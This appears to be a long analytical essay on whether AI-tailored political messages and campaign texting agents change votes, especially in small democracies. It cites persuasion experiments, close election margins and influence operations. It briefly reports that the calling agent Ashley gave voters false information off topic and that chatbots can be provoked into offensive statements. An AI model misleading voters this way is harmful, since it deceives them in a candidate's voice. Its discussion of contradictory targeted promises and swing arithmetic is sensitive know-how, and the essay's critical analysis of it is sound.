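Psychologists report more success when they match messages to personality, though they have mostly asked people how persuasive a message seems. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied openness to experience, the tendency to seek out new things. In two studies with about 1,240 people in Britain, participants rated real Facebook political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness. The benefit was smaller still when ChatGPT rewrote advertisements for people high or low in openness. With the older GPT-3, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

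Simchon and colleagues calculate that matching could "persuade" about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. They count a person as persuaded if she rates the advertisement above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale, so the figure is not an estimate of votes. They cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, which is a real link but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

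*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 people in total. In one, participants divided 100 points among five AI-written speeches on climate change, each built on a different moral value. Those who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the speech that appealed to that value, but care and purity showed no such pattern. In a stricter test, 320 people each received only one speech. They rated it more persuasive when it fitted their political outlook, but the match did not clearly increase how much they were willing to donate to the politician giving it.

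Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from tailoring because they used simple demographic facts instead of detailed psychological ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that campaigns can obtain facts such as party and age, and that they had measured changes in attitude directly. Their experiment is more relevant to a candidate with an ordinary voter file. A campaign with access to people's private conversations or browsing history might get different results.

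### When the AI knows its opponent

The most striking evidence that personal data makes a message more persuasive comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 900 people a side on a question such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. Each person then debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Half the opponents received data on the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

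When GPT-4 had personal facts about its opponents, the odds that they ended up agreeing more with it were 81% higher than in debates between humans without such facts. This figure combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of replacing a human with an AI, though news reports often attribute it to personalisation alone. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, which gives odds 49% higher (roughly 1.81 ÷ 1.22). That difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), with 150 people in each group. The same facts gave human debaters no detectable advantage, and on topics where opinions were strongest, GPT-4 with the facts no longer had a clear advantage over humans.

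A much larger test with newer models found a far smaller effect. In a 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring messages: telling the chatbot what the person already thought and why, training it on conversations labelled with personal data, and using such data to select its replies. No method increased persuasion by more than one point in any experiment.

### Why the experiments disagree

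Part of the explanation is the message a study uses for comparison. On NATO, the correctly tailored message had more than five times the effect of the wrongly tailored one, but an untailored argument was more persuasive than either. A study that compared only the two tailored messages would have made tailoring look very effective. Simchon's team compared well-matched advertisements with badly matched ones, which doesn't tell a campaign whether either would beat its best general advertisement.

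Tailoring can also change a message's wording without changing its argument. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main point of each text and found that the tailored and untailored messages made very similar arguments. Tappin's team, by contrast, could choose among advertisements that people had already responded to differently.

The length of the message may also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument probably helped. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive chatbots could make more than 25 factual claims in a conversation. A chatbot that makes many arguments depends less on choosing the right one in advance. It can also learn about a person from her replies, so even the "unpersonalised" version adapts to her. Testing the effect of adding her age and party to the instructions therefore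 measures only what those details contribute beyond the conversation.

These experiments also don't cover everything that campaigns hope to gain from tailoring. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of trust in chatbots, distinguishes between matching a message's content to the reader and signalling that someone wrote it for her. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide that it knew anything about the reader, so they tested only the matching. A woman might open a letter that mentions her street when she would have thrown away a leaflet, but their experiment could not detect this because it paid people to read the messages.

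In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* summarised the evidence as still mixed. Most of the individual results come from GPT-4 or older systems, and the newest models in the 2025 study were GPT-4.5 and an early version of Grok 3. These findings are therefore a better guide to what a campaign could do with a voter file in 2025 than to what a current model could do with years of someone's messages.

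### What could be wrong with targeting that adds little?

Some objections to targeting do not depend on how well it works. A campaign that buys a list of people with depression has intruded on them even if the letters it sends them change no votes. Campaigns can also work out things that voters never disclosed. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which software judged people's personalities from 300 Facebook likes more accurately than their spouses did.

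This objection concerns how a campaign gets and uses personal data, which much targeting doesn't need. A candidate can write a leaflet for fishing crews because she knows there is a harbour. Data-protection law covers part of the problem, and the experiments suggest that campaigns would lose little persuasive effect by using less personal data. Tappin's team got the full benefit of targeting by using one trait, and GPT-4's messages were barely more persuasive when it was given nine facts about a person instead of one.

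A harder complaint to answer is that targeting lets a candidate promise different things to different people. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) shows mathematically that a candidate can win an otherwise unwinnable election this way without making a false statement. Suppose the island candidate plans to change harbour fees, and her possible plans lie on a scale from −1 (a deep cut) to 1 (a steep rise), with 0 as the present level. One group of voters would like a small cut, to −0.2, and another a rise, to 0.4. She needs both groups' votes to win. If she tells everyone the same thing, she loses, because any message that attracts one group puts off the other.

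Now suppose she writes to each group privately. She tells those who want a cut that her plan lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and those who want a rise that it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Each range is just attractive enough that the group prefers her plan to leaving fees alone. If her plan lies between −0.4 and 0.2, both statements are true and she wins. The chance of this is 30% if every plan on the scale was equally likely to begin with. But unless she plans no change, one of the groups would have voted against her if it had known the plan.

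The persuasion experiments do not address this danger, because they held the policy fixed and varied the argument for it. But Titova's result depends on voters not comparing their letters and on the other side not advertising. It also doesn't mean that every difference between leaflets is deceptive. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign gave African American churches two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights. He was choosing what to emphasise if he would have stood by the pamphlet in front of any audience, but he would have been using the strategy Titova models if he had told white segregationists that he would leave their laws alone.

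Titova proposes publishing every advertisement, which would also help rivals and reporters answer messages they otherwise never see. The case for publishing is stronger for automated letters than for doorstep conversations, which are also private but which nobody proposes to publish. An assistant can write to every voter in an afternoon, far more people than a few volunteers could talk to, and the campaign could easily publish the letters because they already exist as text.

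Telling people that a message has been tailored to them is a poor safeguard. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which advertisements matched to people's personalities kept an advantage despite pop-up warnings. Matz and colleagues likewise found that telling people an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no clear difference. Even an effective warning would not let a rival correct the message.

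Critics also fear that campaigns will use targeting to find vulnerable people. PsyPost describes research on online advertisements that discouraged voting and went disproportionately to non-White voters in battleground states, in counties with large minority populations. The researchers found lower turnout among people who had seen the advertisements than among similar people who had not, though some other difference between the groups could explain part of the gap. Discouraging people from voting in this way would be wrong even if the advertisements went to everyone, but targeting let the sender concentrate the harm on one group.

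Average effects can hide strong effects on a few people. A message that exploits a gambler's debts could have a strong effect on him and none on the other 99 people in a sample. Hackenburg and Margetts checked whether some groups were easier to sway and found that tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 and over than on younger people. They found no such difference for gender, education, religion, party or political engagement. Because they tested six traits, the age result could be due to chance and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

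### What voters gain from targeting

Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues set out the case in favour in *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025, first published in 2018). They imagine Alice, a 20-year-old who ignores politics but checks Facebook. She sees an advertisement about university funding, reads more about the party behind it and perhaps votes. A national broadcast would probably have missed her or discussed something she did not care about.

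National campaigns tend to concentrate on a few big issues. Targeting gives a party a reason to talk about subjects that matter only to a small group, and lets a small party that cannot afford television reach its most likely supporters. It may also be the only way speakers of a minority language get a leaflet they can read. Targeting can have these benefits even if tailored messages are no more persuasive than general ones. For example, a voter who receives a message about university funding can learn something about it even if she votes for someone else.

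Canvassers have always adapted what they say to the voter, as Working America's did. Few people would want them to recite the same speech to a student and a retired fisherman. An assistant does not wrong the reader merely by adapting a leaflet in the same way, but a campaign that sends thousands of versions should expect more scrutiny than one volunteer on a doorstep.

### What this means for bans on targeting

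OpenAI's ban on campaign messages tailored to particular groups covers both an honest leaflet for new residents and contradictory promises to different voters. The objections to tailoring support more specific rules. An assistant could refuse to use sensitive or inferred personal details, to exploit a reader's weakness, or to give two groups incompatible accounts of the same policy. It can check for incompatible accounts if the candidate asks for all her leaflets in one conversation. The campaign is responsible for publishing every version, and electoral law could require it to do so.

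A blanket ban on tailoring is easier to apply, because a model cannot determine whether a campaign will publish its letters and may have no information about where a list of names came from. But the ban is hard to justify by the persuasive power of tailoring alone. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment and in Argyle's, tailored messages were not measurably more persuasive than a single AI-written message sent to everyone. The case for a ban would be stronger if newer models, or data much richer than a voter file, made tailoring more effective.

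## Can a few thousand messages decide an election in a small democracy?

A message that wins over two people in every thousand makes no difference to most elections, but it could be enough in a constituency where the margin is seven votes. Pacific and Caribbean island states have many small constituencies, and European microstates such as Liechtenstein and San Marino have small national electorates. Iceland and Malta have more voters, but still far fewer than most democracies. The electorate for a council ward or school board in a big country can be just as small.

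### Politics among neighbours

*Clientelism in small states* (Veenendaal and Corbett, 2019) covers 22 Caribbean and Pacific states with fewer than a million inhabitants each, and draws on more than 200 interviews in 15 of them. The average electoral district has over 700,000 people in the United States and about 70,000 in the United Kingdom. In these small states, a district typically has fewer than 10,000 people, and in some fewer than 1,000. Voters meet their representative at the supermarket or in church, and may be related to him.

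This closeness encourages clientelism, in which politicians give people personal benefits in return for support. The benefit may be a refrigerator, a paid electricity bill or, most valuable, a government job. Politicians can usually guess from a person's family and friends how she votes, so they know which voters might be open to an offer. An American campaign would need a voter file and a statistical model to make the same guess. Voters also know what their votes are worth and press politicians for favours. Some accept gifts from every candidate and then vote as they please.

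Policy and ideology matter much less. Caribbean parties often have names such as "Labour" or "Progressive" but few clear differences of principle, and many Pacific states have weak parties or none. Elections can still be bitter. Caribbean governments have punished known opponents by firing them from public jobs, which gives voters a strong reason to care who wins.

Veenendaal and Corbett mostly interviewed politicians and other elites, and they acknowledge that hard data on vote-buying are lacking, so their work is better evidence of how politics works in these states than of how many votes patronage changes. Veenendaal found similar personal politics, dominant governments and patronage in San Marino, St Kitts and Nevis, Seychelles and Palau, according to KITLV's *‘Politics and democracy in microstates’, a new publication by Wouter Veenendaal*. He linked clientelism in Malta to record turnout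 and sharp polarisation, as KITLV's *New publications on clientelism and political stability in Malta and Suriname* reports.

The persuasion experiments took place in much larger countries, so their results may not apply to small democracies. In a Caribbean state, family loyalty to a party may determine votes as firmly as Kalla and Broockman thought party loyalty does in American general elections. Pacific voters often have no party label to guide them. Campaign contact seemed to change more votes in American primaries, where labels don't help either, than in general elections, but the comparison may not hold because Pacific voters are more likely to have a relative on the ballot.

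### Results that turned on a handful of votes

In Grenada's 2003 election, the ruling party won the constituency of Carriacou and Petite Martinique by seven votes, according to Organization of American States observers (OAS 2004). That gave it eight of the 15 seats in parliament. If four of its voters there had switched to the opposition, the opposition would have had the majority. Nationally, the ruling party led by 22,566 votes to 21,445 (ElectionGuide, *Election for Grenadian House of Representatives*).

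In the Marshall Islands, a recount turned a four-vote win for a leading opposition candidate into a six-vote win for a cabinet minister, after officials counted dozens of votes they had rejected the first time. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that this put the governing party ahead by 15 seats to 14, still short of a majority.

Liechtenstein's 2021 election was closer still. The Patriotic Union received 72,361 party votes and the Progressive Citizens' Party 72,319, according to the Government of Liechtenstein's *Amtliches Ergebnis der Landtagswahl 2021* (2021). Each ballot carries 15 votes in the larger of the country's two districts and 10 in the other, so two voters in the larger district could have reversed the 42-vote gap by moving all their votes from the Patriotic Union to the Progressive Citizens' Party. Each party won ten seats, and the Patriotic Union used its lead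 in party votes to claim the post of head of government, according to the Embassy of Liechtenstein's *Liechtenstein Holds Parliamentary Elections*.

Two national votes in small democracies in 2026 were each decided by more than 12,000 votes. Iceland rejected new talks on joining the European Union by 52.8% to 47.2% (PBS News, *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations*, 2026), a margin of about 12,700 votes (Stezhensky, *Icelanders vote 52.8% to 47.2% against resuming EU membership negotiations*, 2026). In Malta, Labour beat the Nationalists by 21,721 first-count votes, 158,444 to 136,723 (Malta's Electoral Commission, *General Election 2026*, 2026).

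| Contest | Winning margin | Switches needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands, one seat after a recount | 6 votes | 4 |
| Grenada 2003, Carriacou and Petite Martinique | 7 votes | 4 |
| Liechtenstein 2021, national party vote | 42 party votes | 2 voters moving full ballots in the larger district |
| Grenada 2003, national vote | 1,121 votes | 561 |
| Iceland 2026, referendum | about 12,700 votes | about 6,350 |
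| Malta 2026, first-count votes | 21,721 votes | 10,861 |

In the closest of these contests, anything that moved four votes could have changed the winner. The OAS observers heard that flights and boats to Carriacou became hard to book just before polling day. The Marshall Islands result changed because officials reconsidered some ballots. An AI-written letter could also have decided the result in either place, but nobody could have shown afterwards that it was the letter rather than the transport problems or the recount.

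It is also hard to predict where a few votes will matter. OAS observers visited 105 of the 124 polling stations on Grenada's main island but sent nobody to Carriacou, because no one had told them the race there was important. An organisation trying to swing the election would have faced the same problem, unless it had better local information or messaged every constituency.

### The arithmetic on the invented island

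The invented island has 3,000 people who usually vote, and the last winner led by 120 votes, or 4%. Suppose the candidate would lose by the same margin this time if she sent no messages. Three numbers give a rough estimate of the votes her messages could switch:

votes switched = people messaged × share who engage × effect on those who engage

The effect is an average over everyone who engages, including people who already supported her. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so 60 switches would produce a tie and 61 would give her the seat.

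The inputs in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the sum works. In every row she contacts all 3,000 voters.

| Assumed campaign | Share who engage | Effect on them | Votes switched | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that few people answer | 2% | 5 points | 3 | 6 |
| The same, but twice as persuasive | 2% | 10 points | 6 | 12 |
| Chatbot that one in five people answer | 20% | 5 points | 30 | 60 |
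| Chatbot that half the voters answer | 50% | 5 points | 75 | 150 |
| Static letter that affects every recipient | 100% | 0.5 points | 15 | 30 |

The chatbot overturns the result only if half the voters answer it. The share who engage matters most because it could plausibly be anything from 1% or 2% to a large part of the island. The effect on those who engage varies less, ranging from about four to ten points in Hause Lin's election experiments. With a five-point effect, the candidate needs 40% of voters to engage to reach a tie. If only 2% engage, all 60 of them would have to switch to her for a tie.

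The static letter wins five times as many votes as the chatbot that few people answer, because the letter does not need a reply. But the half-point effect assumed for the letter may be too high. Kalla and Broockman estimate an average effect of 0.13 points for contact late in a general election, and at that rate 3,000 letters would switch about four votes.

Even the most successful campaign in the table could fail if it ran too early. If the candidate's chatbot reached half the voters a month before polling day and only a third of its effect lasted, the 75 switches would fall to 25 and she would lose by 70 votes. Texts urging people to vote would not close that gap. About 1,000 registered voters on the island usually stay at home, and texts as effective as those in the 2018 American midterms would bring out two or three of them.

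If the margin were seven votes instead of 120, the letter would be more than enough, even with Kalla and Broockman's smaller effect, but the chatbot that few people answer would leave her one vote behind.

### Why the percentage matters more than the number of voters

If the island were a thousand times larger, it would have three million voters and a winning margin of 120,000, still 4%. If a campaign messages everyone, half of them engage and the effect among them is five points, 75,000 people switch and the result is overturned, just as it was on the island. For the same coverage and effect, whether the campaign overturns the result depends on the margin as a percentage. The share of all voters who switch from the winner to the runner-up must be more than half that margin, which is more than 2% on the island, 2.8% in Iceland's referendum and about 3.5% in Malta's election.

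Small states are more vulnerable because messaging everyone is cheap and takes few people. One person with a laptop could write to a whole island in an afternoon. A campaign covering three million people would probably need a larger budget and more staff and suppliers, any of whom might tell a reporter about it.

But human campaigners can cover a small place too. Ten-minute conversations with 3,000 voters would take 500 hours, or 50 hours for each of ten volunteers. In Malta's 2026 campaign, candidates were still visiting voters at home and holding meetings almost every day, according to EDMO's *Malta general election 2026* (2026). Automation therefore helps a popular candidate with many volunteers less than it helps someone without local support, such as a newcomer or an outside organisation.

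Outsiders often have reasons to care who governs a small state. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Foreign State-Sponsored Disinformation in the Pacific Islands* describes how Indonesia wants to reduce Pacific support for West Papuan independence, which politicians in Vanuatu have backed. It also shows how easily people can blame outsiders for local anger. Several analyses of riots in Solomon Islands pointed to political and economic exclusion, not foreign interference.

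Outsiders can reach voters in small democracies through social media. UK government research found that many voters in Fiji, Samoa and Solomon Islands used it to get information about recent elections. Campaigns in small states also cost less. Veenendaal and Corbett report that a Pacific campaign typically cost $20,000 to $40,000 in 2011–12. A foreign backer could match a local candidate's whole budget at that price, although bans on foreign money may make this illegal.

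Few people may be watching an election in a small democracy. When the Organization of American States prepared its mission to Grenada, it found little about the election online, and the country's newspapers came out only once a week. Veenendaal and Corbett cite an account of Pacific governments that stifled investigative journalism and replaced honest auditors.

Even a rich, well-run small democracy can have gaps in its election oversight. ODIHR (2026), the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, visited Iceland six weeks before its referendum. Everyone it met trusted the officials running the vote, but several worried about how little oversight online campaigning had. The European Union's law on large platforms did not yet apply in Iceland, so the authorities depended on existing contacts and voluntary help from the companies. Iceland's centre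 for online safety told ODIHR that it had detected apparently coordinated automated activity during the previous election campaign but could not trace its source.

### What works against automated messages

Personal ties are probably the strongest defence. If a candidate helped pay for a family funeral, a well-argued text from his opponent is unlikely to win that family over. But familiarity could also make people more likely to engage. People who delete messages from strangers may answer one that appears to come from the mother of their child's classmate, so a chatbot that uses a neighbour's name might do better on the island than in a city.

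Voters in a small place are likely to notice some tricks quickly. If the island candidate promised lower harbour fees to one group and higher fees to another, someone would probably compare the two letters. Neighbours would find it harder to discover who paid for an anonymous website, because they can't see the sponsor's bank account.

Voter data can be poor or hard to get. OAS observers worried that Grenada's list of eligible voters was very large for its population, and anyone using such a list would send many messages to people who had died or moved away. In Iceland, a group campaigning against the talks asked for the electronic voter register. The law was unclear about such requests, and officials had not formally replied by the time of ODIHR's visit. A local party worker may not need the register, because she already knows which households are undecided.

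Language can also protect some voters. A model has far less text to learn from in Marshallese or Tuvaluan than in English, so its messages may sound awkward or miss a local joke. This does little to protect voters in the Caribbean states where campaigns use English. Elsewhere, the protection may weaken as models improve, and a local editor can correct the text.

Rivals can use the same tools. If the island candidate's chatbot switches 75 voters and her opponent's switches 60 back, she gains a net 15 votes and the margin changes by 30. Automation could decide the seat only if she had a clear advantage in reach or persuasiveness, or if her rival did not use it. An outside group that starts in secret a few days before the vote may have that advantage.

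### "Do So!" in Trinidad and Tobago

The best-known attempt by an outside firm to swing an election in a small democracy was made by SCL, the British parent company of Cambridge Analytica, in Trinidad and Tobago in 2010. The country has more people than any of the 22 states Veenendaal and Corbett compared. Its populations of African and Indian descent are roughly equal in size, and its voters divide largely along ethnic lines.

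In *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed "Election Engineering" Campaign in Trinidad*, Delić and Bassant reconstructed the campaign from emails, budgets and an interview with Sven Hughes, SCL's former head of elections. In April 2010, Hughes and his colleague Alexander Nix met Jack Warner, a football official and opposition politician, in Port of Spain. They agreed that SCL would run a guerrilla marketing campaign to show Warner's party, the United National Congress, what the firm could do, and that Warner would pay for it. His lawyer sent SCL a list of marginal constituencies to target and later mentioned payments of $62,000 to the firm and $15,000 for a licence fee.

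Hughes took the campaign's name from an old man who had made the news by crossing his arms and refusing to let the prime minister onto his property. Hughes drew the poster in his hotel room, with crossed black arms above the words "DO SO!". The campaign spread through graffiti, billboards and music videos, and invited young people to reject politics by not voting.

In a secret recording later used in a Netflix documentary, Nix boasted that young Afro-Trinidadians would stay at home while young Indo-Trinidadians would vote as their parents told them. Hughes denied that the campaign targeted voters by race and said it was meant to help people stand up to the prime minister. But Delić and Bassant obtained a polling report SCL prepared for the party that described the campaign as focused on Afro-Trinidadian voters.

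An opposition coalition that included the United National Congress won the election. Cambridge Analytica's political arm later boasted on its website that it had influenced the result. Delić and Bassant say only that the campaign "may have swayed" the election, and there is no good evidence for a stronger claim. The prime minister already looked vulnerable after three terms in office. SCL also had a commercial reason to claim success, since it hoped for a contract worth $4 million or $5 million, which it never got. Hughes recalled that Nix got into a shouting match with the party's leader during his presentation and had to leave.

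To estimate the campaign's effect, a researcher would need to compare turnout among young Afro-Trinidadians in the targeted constituencies with turnout in similar places the campaign did not reach. Nix's boast and the election result are not enough to establish the effect.

In 2019 Charles Kriel, an adviser to a British parliamentary inquiry into disinformation, told a committee of Trinidad and Tobago's parliament that the country had been a guinea pig for the Brexit campaign. He said Brexit had in turn been a test run for the 2016 American election, according to Stabroek News' *Cambridge Analytica used Trinidad as guinea pig before Brexit, US elections* (2019). Even if Cambridge Analytica reused its methods, that would not show they had worked in Trinidad and Tobago. The New Statesman reports that evidence has since accumulated against the idea that the firm decided either the Brexit vote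 or Donald Trump's election.

The campaign was objectionable even if it changed nothing. It was astroturfing, because it presented an opposition politician's project as a youth movement, and it was also an attempt at demobilisation. The posters were public, but Warner's part in paying for them stayed hidden until after the documentary came out nine years later. AI could have produced the artwork more cheaply, but a man drawing by hand in a hotel room had done it adequately. The firm also needed Warner's money and his lawyer's list of constituencies, neither of which an AI assistant would have supplied.

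### AI in small-state elections in 2025 and 2026

Trinidad and Tobago voted again in 2025, this time with AI-generated memes, audio and video attacking the party leaders. Indrani Bachan-Persad of the University of the West Indies found that this material did not appear to influence voters much, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *AI had limited effect in 2025 election but may impact future ones*. People largely dismissed it as satire or picong, the local tradition of teasing. She thought the economy, the government's record and party loyalty mattered more. Her study covered campaign content and was not an experiment, so it cannot rule out a small effect. She warned that fakes could be much harder to recognise by the next election.

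The most detailed case comes from Malta in 2026. BusinessNow.mt's *Suspected influence operation ran prior to general election, study finds* reports that the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO), which studies disinformation, found a suspected influence operation in favour of the governing Labour Party. Someone registered five web domains between March and early May, four of them before the prime minister called the election. Some of the sites posed as news outlets and mixed copied local articles with rambling ones that appeared to be AI-written.

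The related Facebook pages had several thousand followers, most of them fake. Posts could attract hundreds of reactions within minutes from bots or fake accounts, though some reached many real people after Labour-supporting groups shared them. Nearly all the people managing the pages were outside Malta, but two related Instagram accounts were based there and the content showed good local knowledge. MedDMO therefore could not tell whether a foreign group had run the operation or a Maltese one had hired help abroad. Four names were listed as paying for the advertisements, and the investigators could not establish who was really behind them.

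MedDMO did not measure the operation's effect on votes. To account for Labour's lead, the operation would have had to win over almost 11,000 people, which seems unlikely for pages with a few thousand mostly fake followers. MedDMO's *Malta 2026 General Election Watch* notes that the gap between the parties had narrowed considerably since the previous election, but many other things could explain that. AI images that nobody meant to pass off as real also circulated widely, such as one of the Nationalist leader as Moses parting the sea for traffic. EDMO, a European network that includes MedDMO, warned that such images can still stick in people's minds. Some Facebook users mistook AI-altered Labour billboards for real ones.

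Malta's short campaign left little time to organise a response. The prime minister called the election only 33 days before the vote, and MedDMO's team had to join the platforms' system for reporting urgent problems at short notice, according to MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the rapid response system during Malta’s 2026 general elections*. In the last days of Cyprus's 2026 campaign, one group of anonymous advertisers spread invented opinion polls. EDMO's *Anonymous third party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* found that platforms often acted only after such advertisements had reached large audiences.

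The possibility of fakery can also help politicians deny accusations. Caribbean National Weekly reported that during the Bahamas' 2026 campaign, the deputy prime minister rejected damaging claims about himself and warned voters about AI-generated documents. He may well have been right, but his statement is not independent evidence that anyone used AI. In a country with few reporters, voters may have little help deciding whether to believe the document or the politician.

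The evidence from small states is thin. None of these investigations measured how many votes AI content changed, and none describes a chatbot talking with a large share of an electorate, which was the only case in the island table that overturned the result. The wider record also gives no sign that unnoticed fakes have decided elections. CIVICUS (2025), an international alliance of civil society groups, concluded that the "deepfake election" many people feared in 2024 and 2025 did not happen, although manipulated media continued to damage trust.

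Some governments are trying to improve their monitoring. In December 2025, Fiji's elections office and its Online Safety Commission signed a three-year agreement to work together on harmful online content (International IDEA, *Fiji strengthens electoral integrity through new partnership*). The commissioner confirmed that the agreement covers AI-generated falsehoods (Fiji Sun, *AI-Generated fake content to be policed*, 2025).

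AI can also do some of the checking. During Iceland's referendum, the independent project ESB Vaktin used Claude to help analyse public claims about the European Union and write weekly summaries, which a statistician reviewed before publication. Iceland has only one printed national daily left, so it has few people to do that work by hand.

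## What changes when the AI itself talks to voters?

The persuasion experiments don't show how many voters would answer a campaign's chatbot. American campaigns used texting agents widely in 2026, and roughly one or two voters in a hundred usually answered.

Campaigns first used AI to talk to voters through automated phone calls. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI called Ashley to call likely primary voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Ashley told voters it was an AI and was recording the call, and offered to put them in touch with a person when it couldn't answer a question. Its makers had combined more than 20 AI models and, according to iNFOnews, would not say whether any came from companies that ban the use of their models for political campaigning.

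The agents that made the news in 2026 sent text messages. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, and that campaigns in India and Brazil use WhatsApp heavily.

### How many voters reply

The largest well-documented programme took place before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used an AI agent from the start-up Convos. It texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so we can't tell from the result what the texts achieved. If one in 25 of those who replied changed their vote, as in Hause Lin's American experiment, the programme changed about 400 votes.

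| Programme | Texts | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | To over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 replies | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, first half of 2026 | 2.5 million | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | About 1% |
| A Washington-focused campaign | Nearly 71,000 | Replies | 2% |

Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, also told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. That seems to contradict his totals, unless he counts only longer exchanges as conversations. He said 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, which is 0.5% to 2% of everyone contacted.

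The figures CMOtech published for the Washington-focused campaign also show that not every reply led to a conversation. Nearly 14% of the people who "engaged" became donors, making 115 contributions, so at most about 820 people engaged. But a 2% response to 71,000 texts is about 1,400 replies. All these numbers come from companies promoting AI texting or from a group that used it.

If the candidate on the invented island texted 3,000 voters and 1% replied, a volunteer could answer all 30 replies by hand. Neighbours might be more willing to reply than strangers in Wisconsin, but a campaign needs software to write its answers only if its list is long or its voters reply unusually often.

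### How a texting agent works

The details vary between companies, but the process is broadly the same.

1. **The campaign chooses a contact list.** It might pick undecided voters, as Defend Our Courts did, or past donors.
2. **It sends an opening text.** A person writes and sends this in almost all cases, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR. Convos recommends a short introduction and a question. One Wisconsin text came from "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions".
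3. **A language model takes over when someone replies.** The campaign has already supplied approved material, such as the candidate's biography and policies, and instructions on how to engage voters. For Taylor, Convos used her voting history, her positions and details about the election that voters had asked about, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.
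4. **The agent answers and continues the exchange.** Convos promises a reply within 30 seconds, in any language. The agent also has to recognise when someone wants the texts to stop, even if she doesn't use a standard word such as "stop".
5. **The system records what the voter said.** A campaign can read individual conversations or ask for a summary of the most common concerns.
6. **The campaign uses the record.** It can change its next message, or ask a sympathetic voter to volunteer or give money.

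### What differs from a volunteer with a script

Volunteers and AI agents both work from approved material, and both make mistakes. But when a volunteer talks to a voter, at least one person on the campaign's side hears the conversation, while an agent may talk to a voter with no one from the campaign listening. The agent's transcripts document its conversations better than doorstep conversations are documented, but reading 10,000 of them at two minutes each would take staff more than 300 hours, so the campaign may never look at most of them.

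This matters most when the agent gets something wrong. Tom Carroll, Convos's chief executive, told Wisconsin Public Radio that his product, unlike ChatGPT, relied only on data from Defend Our Courts. That should reduce errors, but voters can ask about subjects the campaign's material does not cover. Swenson reports in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that when the Associated Press tested Ashley, the agent described Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic.

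An agent could also make a promise that the candidate hasn't made. If a volunteer on the island wrongly says that the candidate will halve harbour fees, she misleads one household, but an agent could repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, in writing and from the candidate's own number. Opponents may try to provoke such mistakes. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive campaigns, told NPR that people can lead chatbots into saying "pretty horrific things", which would be worse in a candidate's voice.

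Canvassers have long noted which issues a voter raised. An agent keeps her exact words, including anything she mentions in passing about her health or family, and it collects them while trying to win her vote. Santalucia said some people talk to his firm's agent for hours. A voter who accepts the agent's offer to answer her questions may not expect the campaign to study them afterwards. The record can serve her interests if the candidate uses it to learn what people need, but the campaign could equally use it to choose which of her worries to play on.

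She may also think she is texting a person. Some companies train their agents to sound like the candidate. Campaigns & Elections reported that Convos encourages clients to disclose the AI in the opening text, but campaigns can choose not to, although a few American states require disclosure. Stefanie Party, a voter in Ohio who was getting up to five political texts a day, told NPR, "You really can't tell who they're coming from."

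### The case for letting an agent answer

Companies that sell AI agents argue that without one, voters who text a campaign usually get no reply. In Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, Carroll describes campaigns that send texts easily but cannot keep up with the responses. Voters ask where to vote or dispute a policy, and a few staff members soon have thousands of messages to answer. With an agent, a voter can text the campaign at any hour until the election and get an answer.

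Candidates with few staff make a similar argument. Ace Parsi, the West Virginia Democrat who dislikes AI, was a long shot in a strongly Republican state. He told CBS News that his campaign wanted people to feel "seen and listened to", and that an agent was another way to do that. Daniels told PoliticsPA that Ashley allowed two-way conversations with voters on a scale that had been "all but impossible". Daniels's district had many refugees, and Ashley could speak more than 20 languages, which few volunteer teams could match.

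The argument is convincing for questions of fact. A voter who wants to know when the polls close loses nothing by getting a correct answer from software. The argument is weaker when she wants to debate policy, because the system may be more persuasive in text than a professional canvasser and she has no chance of persuading it. A volunteer might come away with doubts and pass them on to the candidate. The voter can also infer something about the candidate's support from the volunteer's willingness to give up an evening, but not from an automated text.

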